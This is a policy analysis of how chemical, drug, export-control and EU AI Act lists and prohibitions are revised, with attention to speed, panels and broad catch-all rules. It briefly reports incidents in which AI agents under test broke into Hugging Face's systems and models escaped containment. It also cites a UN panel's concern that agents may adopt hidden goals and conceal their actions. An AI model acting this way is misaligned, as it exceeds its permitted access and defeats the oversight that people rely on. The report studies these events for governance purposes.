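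The committee now meets about once a year. Isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid that can be stronger than fentanyl, appeared in Europe in 2019. The committee reviewed it in October 2020, and the Commission listed it in April 2021. That was about two years after the drug appeared, roughly a third of the time they needed for mephedrone. Under the 1961 treaty, which covers opioids, a listing binds each government as soon as it receives notice. Sellers still had other unlisted drugs to offer, and the Commission added a close relative of isotonitazene in March 2025.

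Political delay was much longer for cannabis. In January 2019 WHO recommended removing it from the strictest category of the 1961 treaty. The Commission postponed the vote twice and approved the change in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. Neither treaty sets a deadline for a vote.

A panel can also stop a listing. In 2015 China wanted international controls on ketamine, which some people use recreationally. WHO advised against them because ketamine is an important anaesthetic in hospitals that lack the equipment for safer alternatives, and the Commission postponed its decision. WHO was considering the harm to patients who might lose access to the drug, which a drug-control agency could easily underestimate, though people who mainly want fast listings may see its advice as obstruction.

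### What makes a panel effective

David Cash and colleagues argue in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that scientific advice is most likely to influence decisions when its users find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. For instance, appointing more industry experts may make the advice more practical but lead outsiders to trust it less.

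In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson credits much of the Montreal Protocol's rapid tightening to its technology panels. Companies lobbying governments had reasons to exaggerate how hard a chemical was to replace. On the panels, they worked with engineers from competing firms and customers, who could challenge such claims. Some companies also gained commercially by learning about substitutes early.

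This arrangement works best when a substitute exists and some companies can profit from it. It may work less well when most of the experts belong to firms that would lose from a restriction. Brian Gareau (2013), in *From Precaution to Profit*, argues that the United States used exemptions to protect its strawberry growers from the phase-out of methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer. The growers' defenders replied that substitutes were less effective in some fields. The exemptions eventually shrank, but they prolonged use of a chemical that developed countries had agreed to stop using by 2005.

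Outside experts can watch for undue influence if they are allowed to attend meetings. Thirty members and 109 observers from 56 organisations attended the Stockholm committee's 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Observers can include industry lobbyists as well as campaigners, so their presence makes pressure more visible without necessarily reducing it.

Defenders of slow panels usually argue that careful review prevents mistakes and makes a listing easier to accept. That is probably true of the Stockholm committee's early stages, but the year-long wait between meetings is harder to justify. Temporary controls can reduce the harm from a long review. Under the 1961 drug treaty, for example, the Commission can ask governments to control a suspected drug while WHO studies it.

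### The EU's AI panel

The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help the Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Its members advise on how to test and classify models, and can carry out evaluations for the Commission. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The rules for these models had begun to apply ten months earlier.

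The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". It can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. It can also issue one if a model seems to meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk, such as training with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members prepare an alert on their own initiative. A simple majority must approve it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require the company to act. None of the chemical or drug panels can force such a quick response.

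But an alert concerns only a particular model. In response, the Commission can at most investigate the model, order measures against it or place it under the Act's existing duties for models with systemic risk. The panel cannot add a prohibition or change a threshold.

The AI Office also has considerable control over the process. Under the European Commission's *Recital 163*, alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the implementing regulation allows the office to close an alert without following up. If the office asks the panel for more evidence, the two-week period does not start until the panel has supplied it.

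Getting that evidence could be difficult. A third of the members must support a request for a company's documents, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The office also helps run the panel's secretariat. Members receive fees for tasks the office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. An expert with a full-time job may therefore find it easier to answer the Commission's questions than to look for risks the Commission has missed.

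By late November 2026 the panel had held two regular meetings and a special one. It had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It was still deciding the scope of its first work on topics such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It does not appear to have issued an alert, but outsiders might not learn of one immediately because the rules let the Commission keep confidential information out of the panel's published opinions.

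### The UN's AI panel

The UN panel has a broader subject and weaker powers. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members are to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They produce an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs on topics they choose. Military AI is outside their mandate.

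The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days. No government has to respond. Even a clear finding that some kind of AI system was too dangerous to build would not put a proposed ban on anyone's agenda.

The General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to a UN meeting record. The panel published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, less than five months later, on 1 July. The report's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also said that if a body waits for proof before acting, clear evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

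The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and raised the more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping this incident gave no assurance that humans could control more capable agents.

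The panel assessed the incident within months, much faster than the Stockholm committee usually completes one stage of a review. It was faster partly because it only had to explain the evidence, not draft a restriction that courts could apply or that governments with opposing interests would accept. The next annual report is due for the Dialogue in May 2027.

Critics have already questioned the panel's neutrality. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. Salvaggio accepts that the wording draws on earlier OECD and EU definitions, but argues that policies relying on the report could repeat the omission. If a panel advised on a control list, such an omission would be a practical as well as a philosophical problem, because the definition could determine whether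 a rule applied to a developer, an operator or only a finished system.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that the UN's AI panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The UN requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure doesn't remove them. The EU's stricter rules exclude anyone who works for or has a contract with an AI provider, but an expert whose research depends on a donor with shares in an AI company might still pass this test. Excluding everyone with such links would make the panels more independent, but could remove many of the people who know the latest models best.

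In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for developing countries at the UN, argues that scientific panels need both freedom from political influence and political support. Governments do not have to approve the UN panel's findings, which helps keep it independent. But American opposition weakens its political support, because many of the companies the panel studies are in the United States.

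The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in its 2027–28 session. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), some campaigners already want EU leaders to support another institution, a Technology Stability Board that Canada proposed.

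## Can broad definitions and catch-all clauses replace frequent updates?

A panel or agency can start updating a list only after someone notices a new variant, but a broader rule can cover variants nobody has made yet. Governments have written such rules by banning a purpose, listing a whole family of substances, controlling anything sent to a dangerous user, or setting a threshold that changes by formula. These methods can make updates less urgent, but the chemical, drug and export regimes that use them have all kept their lists.

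### Banning a purpose

The general purpose criterion in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by intended use. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

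The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules don't list chlorine because waterworks and factories use so much of it. A waterworks may store tonnes, but a bomb filled with a few kilograms is a chemical weapon. OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018, which was a violation without any change to the schedules. The convention also requires the quantity of a toxic chemical to fit its permitted purpose, which makes intentions easier to judge. A laboratory that tests gas detectors might need a few grams of a nerve agent, so if inspectors found a tonne there, they could reject that explanation without knowing what the staff intended.

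The Novichok used in Salisbury was already illegal for the same reason 20 months before the parties agreed to list it. Listing added duties to declare such chemicals and admit inspectors. The criterion also covers terrorism and assassination, uses its drafters had hardly considered. Kelle notes that they mainly wanted to prevent chemical warfare between states.

Governments still have to enforce the ban. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries used the Convention's clarification procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny with an unlisted Novichok. By Kelle's account, Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions. The next month 55 countries repeated the request, but they did not demand a challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest tool. Listing that Novichok probably would not have made Russia more cooperative.

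### Listing the fentanyl family

Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Hospitals use it, but it also causes many overdose deaths. A chemist can alter the molecule slightly to make an analogue, which may have a similar effect but not be on the list of controlled drugs. In the United States, the strictest part of that list is Schedule I, which covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

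Until 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed analogues one at a time. In an emergency, it can put a drug in Schedule I for up to two years, and for a third year while it works on a permanent listing. It must first review how people are abusing the drug and the risk to public health, and give 30 days' notice. According to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), DEA officials said a temporary order typically took more than a year, during which further analogues appeared.

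The United States already had a catch-all clause for such drugs. Since 1986 prosecutors have been able to treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a listed drug in both structure and effect. But both sides could call expert chemists, and juries had to choose between them. Officials told GAO that one substance counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), some synthetic drugs may not qualify because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several kinds of drug.

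On 6 February 2018 DEA issued a temporary order covering the whole family. The order defined a "fentanyl-related substance" by five possible changes to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings. A substance with one or more of these changes is in Schedule I unless it is already listed elsewhere. A prosecutor needs a laboratory to identify the molecule but no longer has to prove its effect on people. The definition covers thousands of compounds, including many that nobody has made.

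DEA could not easily make the order permanent because it needed a scientific evaluation from the health department, which doubted that it could evaluate so many compounds at once. Congress extended the order several times and then wrote the definition into law in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act) of 16 July 2025. The Act lets the government publish a list of known members of the family, but a compound that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not listed.

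### Did new analogues become rarer?

GAO compared laboratory reports of drugs that police and other agencies had obtained before and after the 2018 order.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of analogues not listed by name | 7,058 in 2016–17 | 787 in 2018–19 |
| Reports of 11 analogues that DEA listed by name shortly before the order | Included above until listed | 5,065 in 2018–19 |
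| Reports of all analogues and related compounds | 28,464 in 2016–17 | 43,967 in 2018–19 |
| New analogues identified | 26 in 25 months | 12 in 30 months |

Most of the 89% fall in the first row comes from the change in what counts as unlisted. Adding back the 11 analogues that DEA had just listed by name gives 5,852 reports, a fall of 17%. Reports of all analogues and related compounds, including ingredients, rose by 54%.

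The last row is better evidence that the order worked. New analogues appeared about once a month before the order and about once every two and a half months after it. The later ones were also much rarer on the street. Police and other agencies reported one earlier analogue, acryl fentanyl, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as often as all 12 later ones combined.

GAO did not try to establish the cause. It had only two years of data after the order, and China imposed its own controls on the fentanyl family in May 2019. The order probably made inventing new analogues less worthwhile, but whether it reduced the supply of dangerous opioids is much less clear. Border seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China fell from 352 in fiscal 2018 to 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period.

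Prosecutors had used the new definition in only eight cases by December 2020. That could mean the order deterred traffickers, but at least 143 of the 194 fentanyl-analogue cases in fiscal 2019 involved a Schedule I drug that prosecutors could charge instead.

### Useful drugs inside the definition, dangerous ones outside

Researchers objected that a definition based on structure would cover harmless and useful compounds. By March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 members of the family and found that all had a high potential for abuse, which suggests that DEA had drawn the definition reasonably well. But DEA had also listed by name 31 analogues that would otherwise have fallen within the definition, and five of them have medical uses, including remifentanil, a painkiller for surgery. A similar drug discovered now would start in Schedule I, where research needs extra approvals and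 can carry a stigma.

Civil-rights groups worried that people could go to prison over a compound with no effect. The concern is serious because trafficking 100 grams of a mixture with a detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue carries at least ten years in prison, and the HALT Fentanyl Act applies such minimum sentences to the whole family.

The Act makes research easier by letting scientists who already have a Schedule I or II registration start some government-funded projects 30 days after notifying DEA. But the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) points out that Congress did not include a fast way to remove harmless compounds. The law therefore controls new compounds immediately, but removing a harmless one may take years. In 2019, a group of federal agencies had recommended that DEA act within 90 days when the health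 department found that a compound had no potential for abuse.

The definition is also too narrow to cover every substitute. Nitazenes are synthetic opioids from the 1950s that can be stronger than fentanyl but have a different core structure. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* attributes their emergence to restrictions on fentanyl and its derivatives. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* describes only an association between the American and Chinese bans and the spread of other opioids.

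DEA went back to temporary orders for nitazenes, including one in August 2025, according to DEA's *Nitazenes*. Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills to list the whole nitazene family, including the *Nitazene Control Act* (2025). The objection about useful compounds applies here too, since *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* reports a new nitazene that might treat pain and opioid addiction. Listing by family requires fewer updates, but the government still needs one whenever dealers move to a new family.

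Congress could have defined the drugs by their effect instead. A 2019 bill would have covered every substance that activates the main opioid receptor. That definition would be much harder to design around, but it would also include morphine. And no one would know whether a new compound was illegal until it had been tested. DEA chose to define the drugs by chemical structure to avoid that uncertainty. Health officials pointed out that including a drug's effect in the definition would leave fewer harmless compounds to remove later.

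### Export catch-alls and private letters

Most goods are not on any export control list. Under a catch-all clause, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or the government tells it, that the item is for a weapons programme or another restricted use. The United States adopted broad catch-all clauses in the early 1990s, after Iraq had bought ordinary industrial equipment for its weapons programmes. Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation contains a similar clause.

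Suppose a company makes a vacuum pump just below the specification on the control list. It can sell the pump to a food-packaging firm without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the buyer is enriching uranium for a bomb. Governments can therefore stop the second sale without adding the pump to the list.

The difficulty is proving what the exporter knew. US rules count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so a seller can't ignore obvious signs. But a buyer with a convincing cover story may get the pump, and a cautious seller may turn away an innocent customer because it cannot rule out a weapons link.

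BIS can settle whether a licence is needed by telling a company that a particular product or customer requires one. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. BIS does not have to publish a rule, and it can give notice orally as long as it follows up in writing within two working days. On 26 August 2022 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The published controls on such chips took effect eight weeks later. BIS used the same power to require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025.

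In late May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers of chip-design software by letter that they needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after trade talks. Letters suited this market because three of them covered most of the supply. For a product with hundreds of manufacturers, a published rule would be simpler, because BIS would otherwise have to find and notify each one.

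The public learned of these letters largely because companies told their investors. A privately owned company might not disclose a letter, which would make it harder for anyone outside the government to judge whether BIS treats similar companies alike.

### Thresholds that update themselves

A formula can also change a threshold automatically. This is rare in technology control, but American merger law has an example. Companies must notify the government before large mergers. In 2000, Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million and tied later changes to the size of the economy. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million without another vote. The formula works well because government statisticians measure the economy anyway, and no merging company can noticeably change the result.

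The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, contained something similar. It controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted models less powerful than the best one whose weights were public, so the control would have loosened automatically as better public models appeared. This made sense because restricting a model is fairly pointless if anyone can download a stronger one. But a developer, including one in China, could have loosened the American control by publishing a better model.

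A formula meant to keep a control equally strict might instead have to lower the threshold over time. If better training methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> after three years to keep covering that ability. Governments would need an agreed measure of that progress, and companies would have good reason to dispute it. Developers would also need to know before a long training run which threshold applied, so the formula would have to fix the number in advance.

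### When a broad rule is enough

A broad definition works best when the things it covers have few lawful uses. The Novichok entries burden industry very little despite their breadth. The fentanyl definition is more of a burden because some of the substances it covers could become medicines. A similarly broad definition of advanced computer chips would affect a large part of the economy.

A ban on a purpose works best when someone's actions make the purpose obvious. The purpose is clear when someone smears a nerve agent on a door handle, but a warehouse of industrial chemicals could have many purposes. Kelle points out that the people who apply the Convention may struggle to tell whether someone intends a chemical as a weapon. Even deciding whether a molecule belongs to a listed family can require a chemist or specialised software, but another laboratory can check that finding. If inspectors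 had to judge a factory by its owner's intentions, an accused government could dispute almost every report.

Such disputes can last longer than an ordinary update. The parties took 19 years to decide that the Convention's law enforcement exception does not cover gas like that used in the Moscow theatre siege.

The safest arrangement is a broad ban supplemented by a list of specific items. The ban makes a new variant illegal from the start, and a later update to the list can give inspectors and honest companies the details they need. The HALT Fentanyl Act, with its optional list of known compounds, and the Chemical Weapons Convention both work this way. A slow update does less damage under such a rule because it delays inspection rather than the ban.

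The American chip controls had no broad ban covering chips below their thresholds, so Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to ordinary Chinese customers for almost a year. BIS could have stopped those sales much sooner with a letter, but it waited until it had written a new rule.

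## Which parts of the EU AI Act can be changed quickly, and why not its prohibitions?

The EU AI Act also combines broad bans with detailed lists, but the EU changes them in different ways. The European Commission can update the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for the most powerful models by delegated act, but changing Article 5, the list of banned practices, takes a new law. The EU has added to Article 5 once, and since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Closing that gap took 22 months, and would probably have taken longer if lawmakers had not already been negotiating a bill with a fixed deadline.

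### The limit in the EU treaty

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts to "certain non-essential elements" of a law. When the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, give the Commission the power to adopt these acts, they must define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration, and they can reserve the right to revoke it.

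The treaty doesn't say what counts as essential. Chamon (2013) examines *European Parliament v. Council*, which arose under an older procedure but raised a question that matters just as much for delegated acts. The Council had used a simplified procedure to set rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders. In 2012 the Court of Justice struck down the rules because they gave border guards powers over people that required political choices and could seriously affect fundamental rights.

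Most of the bans in Article 5 involve choices of that kind. Banning live facial recognition by police, for example, means weighing the privacy of everyone in a street against the chance of catching a suspect. But once lawmakers have decided that AI used in hiring is high-risk, adding another hiring tool can reasonably count as a detail.

### What the Commission can change

| Part of the Act | What it does | How the EU can change it |
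| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5 | Bans practices such as emotion recognition at work | New law |
| Annex III, areas | Names eight areas, such as employment and education | New law |
| Annex III, uses | Lists the high-risk uses within each area, such as software that screens job applicants | Delegated act |
| Article 51 | Sets the computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Delegated act |

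High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided the removal doesn't weaken people's overall protection.

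The requirement to stay within an existing area limits what the Commission can add by delegated act. It has said that AI systems energy companies use to collect debts could fall under existing areas, so a delegated act might be enough to add them. But it found that most chatbots that offer emotional support fit none of the listed uses, and none of the eight areas obviously covers them either. Making them all high-risk would probably require a new law, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

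Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" change this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because training has become more efficient. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes the number as "initial" and expected to change. The official text of 27 July 2026 still had 10<sup>25</sup>, so the Commission had not changed the threshold in the Act's first two years. An outdated number does less damage here than in the American chip controls, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold for the same duties.

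Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to these delegated acts, and either can extend that by another three. The objection period for the dual-use export list is two months. The Commission's power to amend Annex III and the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, and either can revoke it at any time. The current text of Article 97, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists every provision that the Commission may amend or supplement by delegated act, and the list does not include Article 5.

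For now, the power over Annex III has little practical use. The same regulation postponed the rules on high-risk uses, including Article 7, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission could arguably amend the list before then, since its power under Article 97 runs from 2024. But a new entry would have no effect, because no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, as a working paper from the Council of the EU points out.

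### The first annual review

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III or Article 5 needs amending (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 112*). The first assessment, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, is dated 20 May 2026.

The Act gives criteria for changing Annex III but none for changing Article 5, so the Commission inferred its own from the purpose of the bans. It will consider a new prohibition only if at least two conditions hold:

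1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and Article 5 doesn't cover it.
2. A gap remains even after taking other EU laws into account.

The Commission then consulted national governments. Most of those at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change Article 5, and nine confirmed this in writing. They said it was too early to judge, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and enforcement would not begin until August 2026.

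A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, of which slightly more than 10% proposed new prohibitions. The Commission treated everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing prohibitions, so the result doesn't show how many actively supported them. Some respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control. Others were worried about addictive design, scams and AI-generated nude images.

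The Commission also looked at 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It examined about 30% of them closely, and roughly two thirds of those, some 760, were possibly connected to Article 5. This evidence is fairly rough because the database uses AI to gather mostly media reports, many incidents happened outside Europe, and the summaries were often too short to classify.

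The incidents did reveal one clear gap. Article 5 already banned AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, but the Commission concluded that those bans did not cover systems that generate sexual deepfakes. Such a system harms the person in the picture without manipulating them into doing anything.

The Commission reached a different conclusion about malware. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malicious software that could, for example, damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk and marked the idea for monitoring. That answer is defensible, since EU criminal law already targets people who supply programs designed mainly for hacking. But criminal law also covers some of what nudification apps produce. Almost every harmful use of AI breaks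 some existing law, so the second condition leaves the Commission much discretion.

The Commission recommended no change to the prohibitions, except on sexual deepfakes. It wrote that a fuller evaluation would be possible only once they had applied for at least a year. By the time it published the report, they had applied for more than 15 months, and its incident data were almost a year old. The next assessment was already due in 2026.

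The review also came too late to start the process of banning nudification apps. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had agreed on the ban 13 days earlier, on 7 May. The Commission's report still described their bill as under negotiation.

### How the ban joined a bill already under way

The Commission proposed that bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, mainly to make the AI Act simpler to apply and to delay the high-risk rules. The proposal contained no new prohibition, although respondents to the consultation had raised the subject months before.

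Pressure grew around the start of 2026, after users of X had its chatbot, Grok, undress women and children in photographs. Members of Parliament and national governments added the ban during the negotiations. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who steered the bill through Parliament, led the effort, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

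| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Article 5 begins to apply, without a ban on these systems | – |
| 18 July 2025 | The consultation closes, with several respondents having raised AI-generated nude images | 166 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, without the ban | 124 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes the ban | 169 |
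| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes Regulation 2026/1744 | 78 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies | 131 |

The EU took 668 days, or 22 months, to close the gap, counting from when Article 5 first applied. Nudification apps were already common by then, so people were using the gap from the first day. Counting from the Grok scandal, closure took about 11 months. Counting from 2019, when an app called DeepNude attracted worldwide attention, it took more than seven years, but the EU had no list of AI prohibitions for most of that time.

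The bill's deadline explains much of the speed. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and lawmakers had to finish before then to delay them. Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

Without the Omnibus, the Commission might have waited for its annual review and then proposed a separate bill. Even if it had proposed the bill the day it published the review's report, and lawmakers had moved as fast as they did on the Omnibus, the EU would have published the law in late January 2027. With the same notice period for companies, the ban would have applied from early June 2027, six months later than it did. The delay would probably have been longer, because this estimate allows no time for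 drafting and a separate bill would have had no deadline.

One reason the EU could ban nudification apps so quickly is that few politicians want to defend them, and the companies that sell them have little respectable support. A ban on emotion recognition at borders would divide governments much more, so the Omnibus is weak evidence that the EU could add other prohibitions this quickly.

### What providers have to prevent

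The new bans cover both companies that provide AI systems and people who use them, but the tests differ. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A provider breaks it in either of two situations.

In the simpler case, the system is intended to make prohibited material. The other case concerns ordinary image generators, which can make almost anything. Their providers are liable if prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can obtain it without significant technical changes to the system, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

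The table applies these tests to images of identifiable adults who have not consented.

| Situation | Provider | User |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs, and someone uses it for that | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |
| A general image generator has no filters, and someone asks it to undress a colleague | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |
| The same generator has up-to-date filters, someone gets around them, and the provider promptly fixes the weakness | Probably complies | Breaks the ban |
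| Someone uses the unfiltered generator to draw landscapes | Breaks the ban | Complies |

"Reproducible" seems to exclude a result that nobody can obtain again, although the regulation doesn't define the word. The phrase about significant technical changes mostly matters for models that anyone can download. If someone retrains such a model on pornography, its original developer may not be responsible for the result. But lawyers will probably argue over how much retraining counts as significant, since a hobbyist can now do a fair amount for little money.

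The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it excludes cartoons. An image of an adult is lawful with explicit consent to that specific image. Consent does not make child sexual abuse material lawful, but there are exceptions for activities such as criminal investigations and testing a system's safeguards.

The safeguards test also reduces the need for future amendments. Under a recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers will therefore have to keep up as filters improve, even if nobody changes the regulation. The disadvantage is that a small company can't look up a number to find out whether it complies, and it risks a fine if it gets this wrong. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky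 (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

### What else changed when lawmakers reopened the Act

The regulation that added these prohibitions weakened or delayed several other duties. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as AI for hiring and border control, by 16 months, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts by a year, to August 2028. It gave companies whose generative AI systems were already on the market four more months to start marking their output as AI-generated. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

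Lawmakers agreed to the main delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and many countries had not set up authorities to enforce the rules. Still, whenever the EU reopens a law, a government or company that dislikes an existing duty can try to change it, so supporters of a new prohibition may have to accept concessions elsewhere to get it. A delegated act avoids this because Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject it.

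### Guidelines can change the reach of a ban

The Commission can also issue guidelines on how it interprets the existing prohibitions, and the Act requires it to do so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. To "increase legal clarity", the European Commission (2025) approved its first set in February 2025, the month the prohibitions began to apply. Guidelines need no vote in Parliament or the Council. They don't bind the courts, though, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as Mondaq notes.

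Guidelines can have nearly the same effect as an amendment when a provision is vague. For example, Annex III already includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote. The Commission plans to clarify whether this covers some systems used to make political deepfakes. If it decides they are covered, the makers of those systems will face the duties for high-risk systems once the rules apply, without any change to the list.

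Companies have good reason to follow the Commission's interpretation. Its AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms, and it can fine the companies behind them. A company can challenge that interpretation in court, but it may have to risk a large fine first.

However, the wording of the law limits how broadly the Commission can interpret it. The Commission could not reasonably claim that a ban on manipulating people covered nudification apps, so it needed lawmakers to act. Guidelines can also be slow. Those on high-risk systems were due by February 2026, but the Commission was still preparing them in May.

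Providers are in a similar position with the new ban on intimate images and abuse material. When it took effect on 2 December, the Commission had only just opened a consultation on draft guidelines. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the final guidelines appear, providers have to judge for themselves what counts as an adequate safeguard.

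### Should the Commission be able to add prohibitions?

The main argument for letting the Commission amend Article 5 by delegated act is speed. If the Commission had drafted a ban on nudification apps within six months of the 2025 consultation, and neither Parliament nor the Council had objected, the ban could have applied from about April 2026, more than seven months earlier than the actual one. Parliament and the Council would have kept a veto, and nobody could have demanded a delay to the high-risk rules in return.

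But this assumes the Commission wanted to act. It left the ban out of the Omnibus in November 2025, although including it would have taken only a few paragraphs. Members of Parliament and national governments saw the need for it sooner than the Commission, which would have held the power.

A veto also gives lawmakers less control than a vote. Stopping a delegated act requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. A prohibition made by delegated act could therefore take effect without either institution voting for it. This is an advantage for a technical entry, but a prohibition can close down a business or restrict what people may create. The Commission could also use this procedure to remove a prohibition that an industry or a foreign government disliked, unless lawmakers limited it to adding prohibitions.

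The treaty may rule out a broad power anyway. If Parliament and the Council let the Commission ban any AI practice it considered harmful, a company could argue that they had delegated an essential part of the law, and the border-patrol case suggests that the company might win.

A narrower power would be safer. Lawmakers could keep the prohibitions in Article 5 and let the Commission maintain an annex of specific techniques that fall under each one. This would help when a company redesigns a manipulative product to avoid the wording of an existing ban, but it would not have helped with nudification apps, because no existing ban covered them.

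## Can any list-revision cycle keep pace with AI?

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses stronger models every year. By one central estimate, the threshold would be about six times too high after a year and 56 times too high after 27 months, roughly the time it took to list Novichoks and to restrict rented chips. Annual revisions could still keep up if governments set the threshold well below the level that worries them, though bans that name a harm need far fewer updates.

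### How fast AI has been improving

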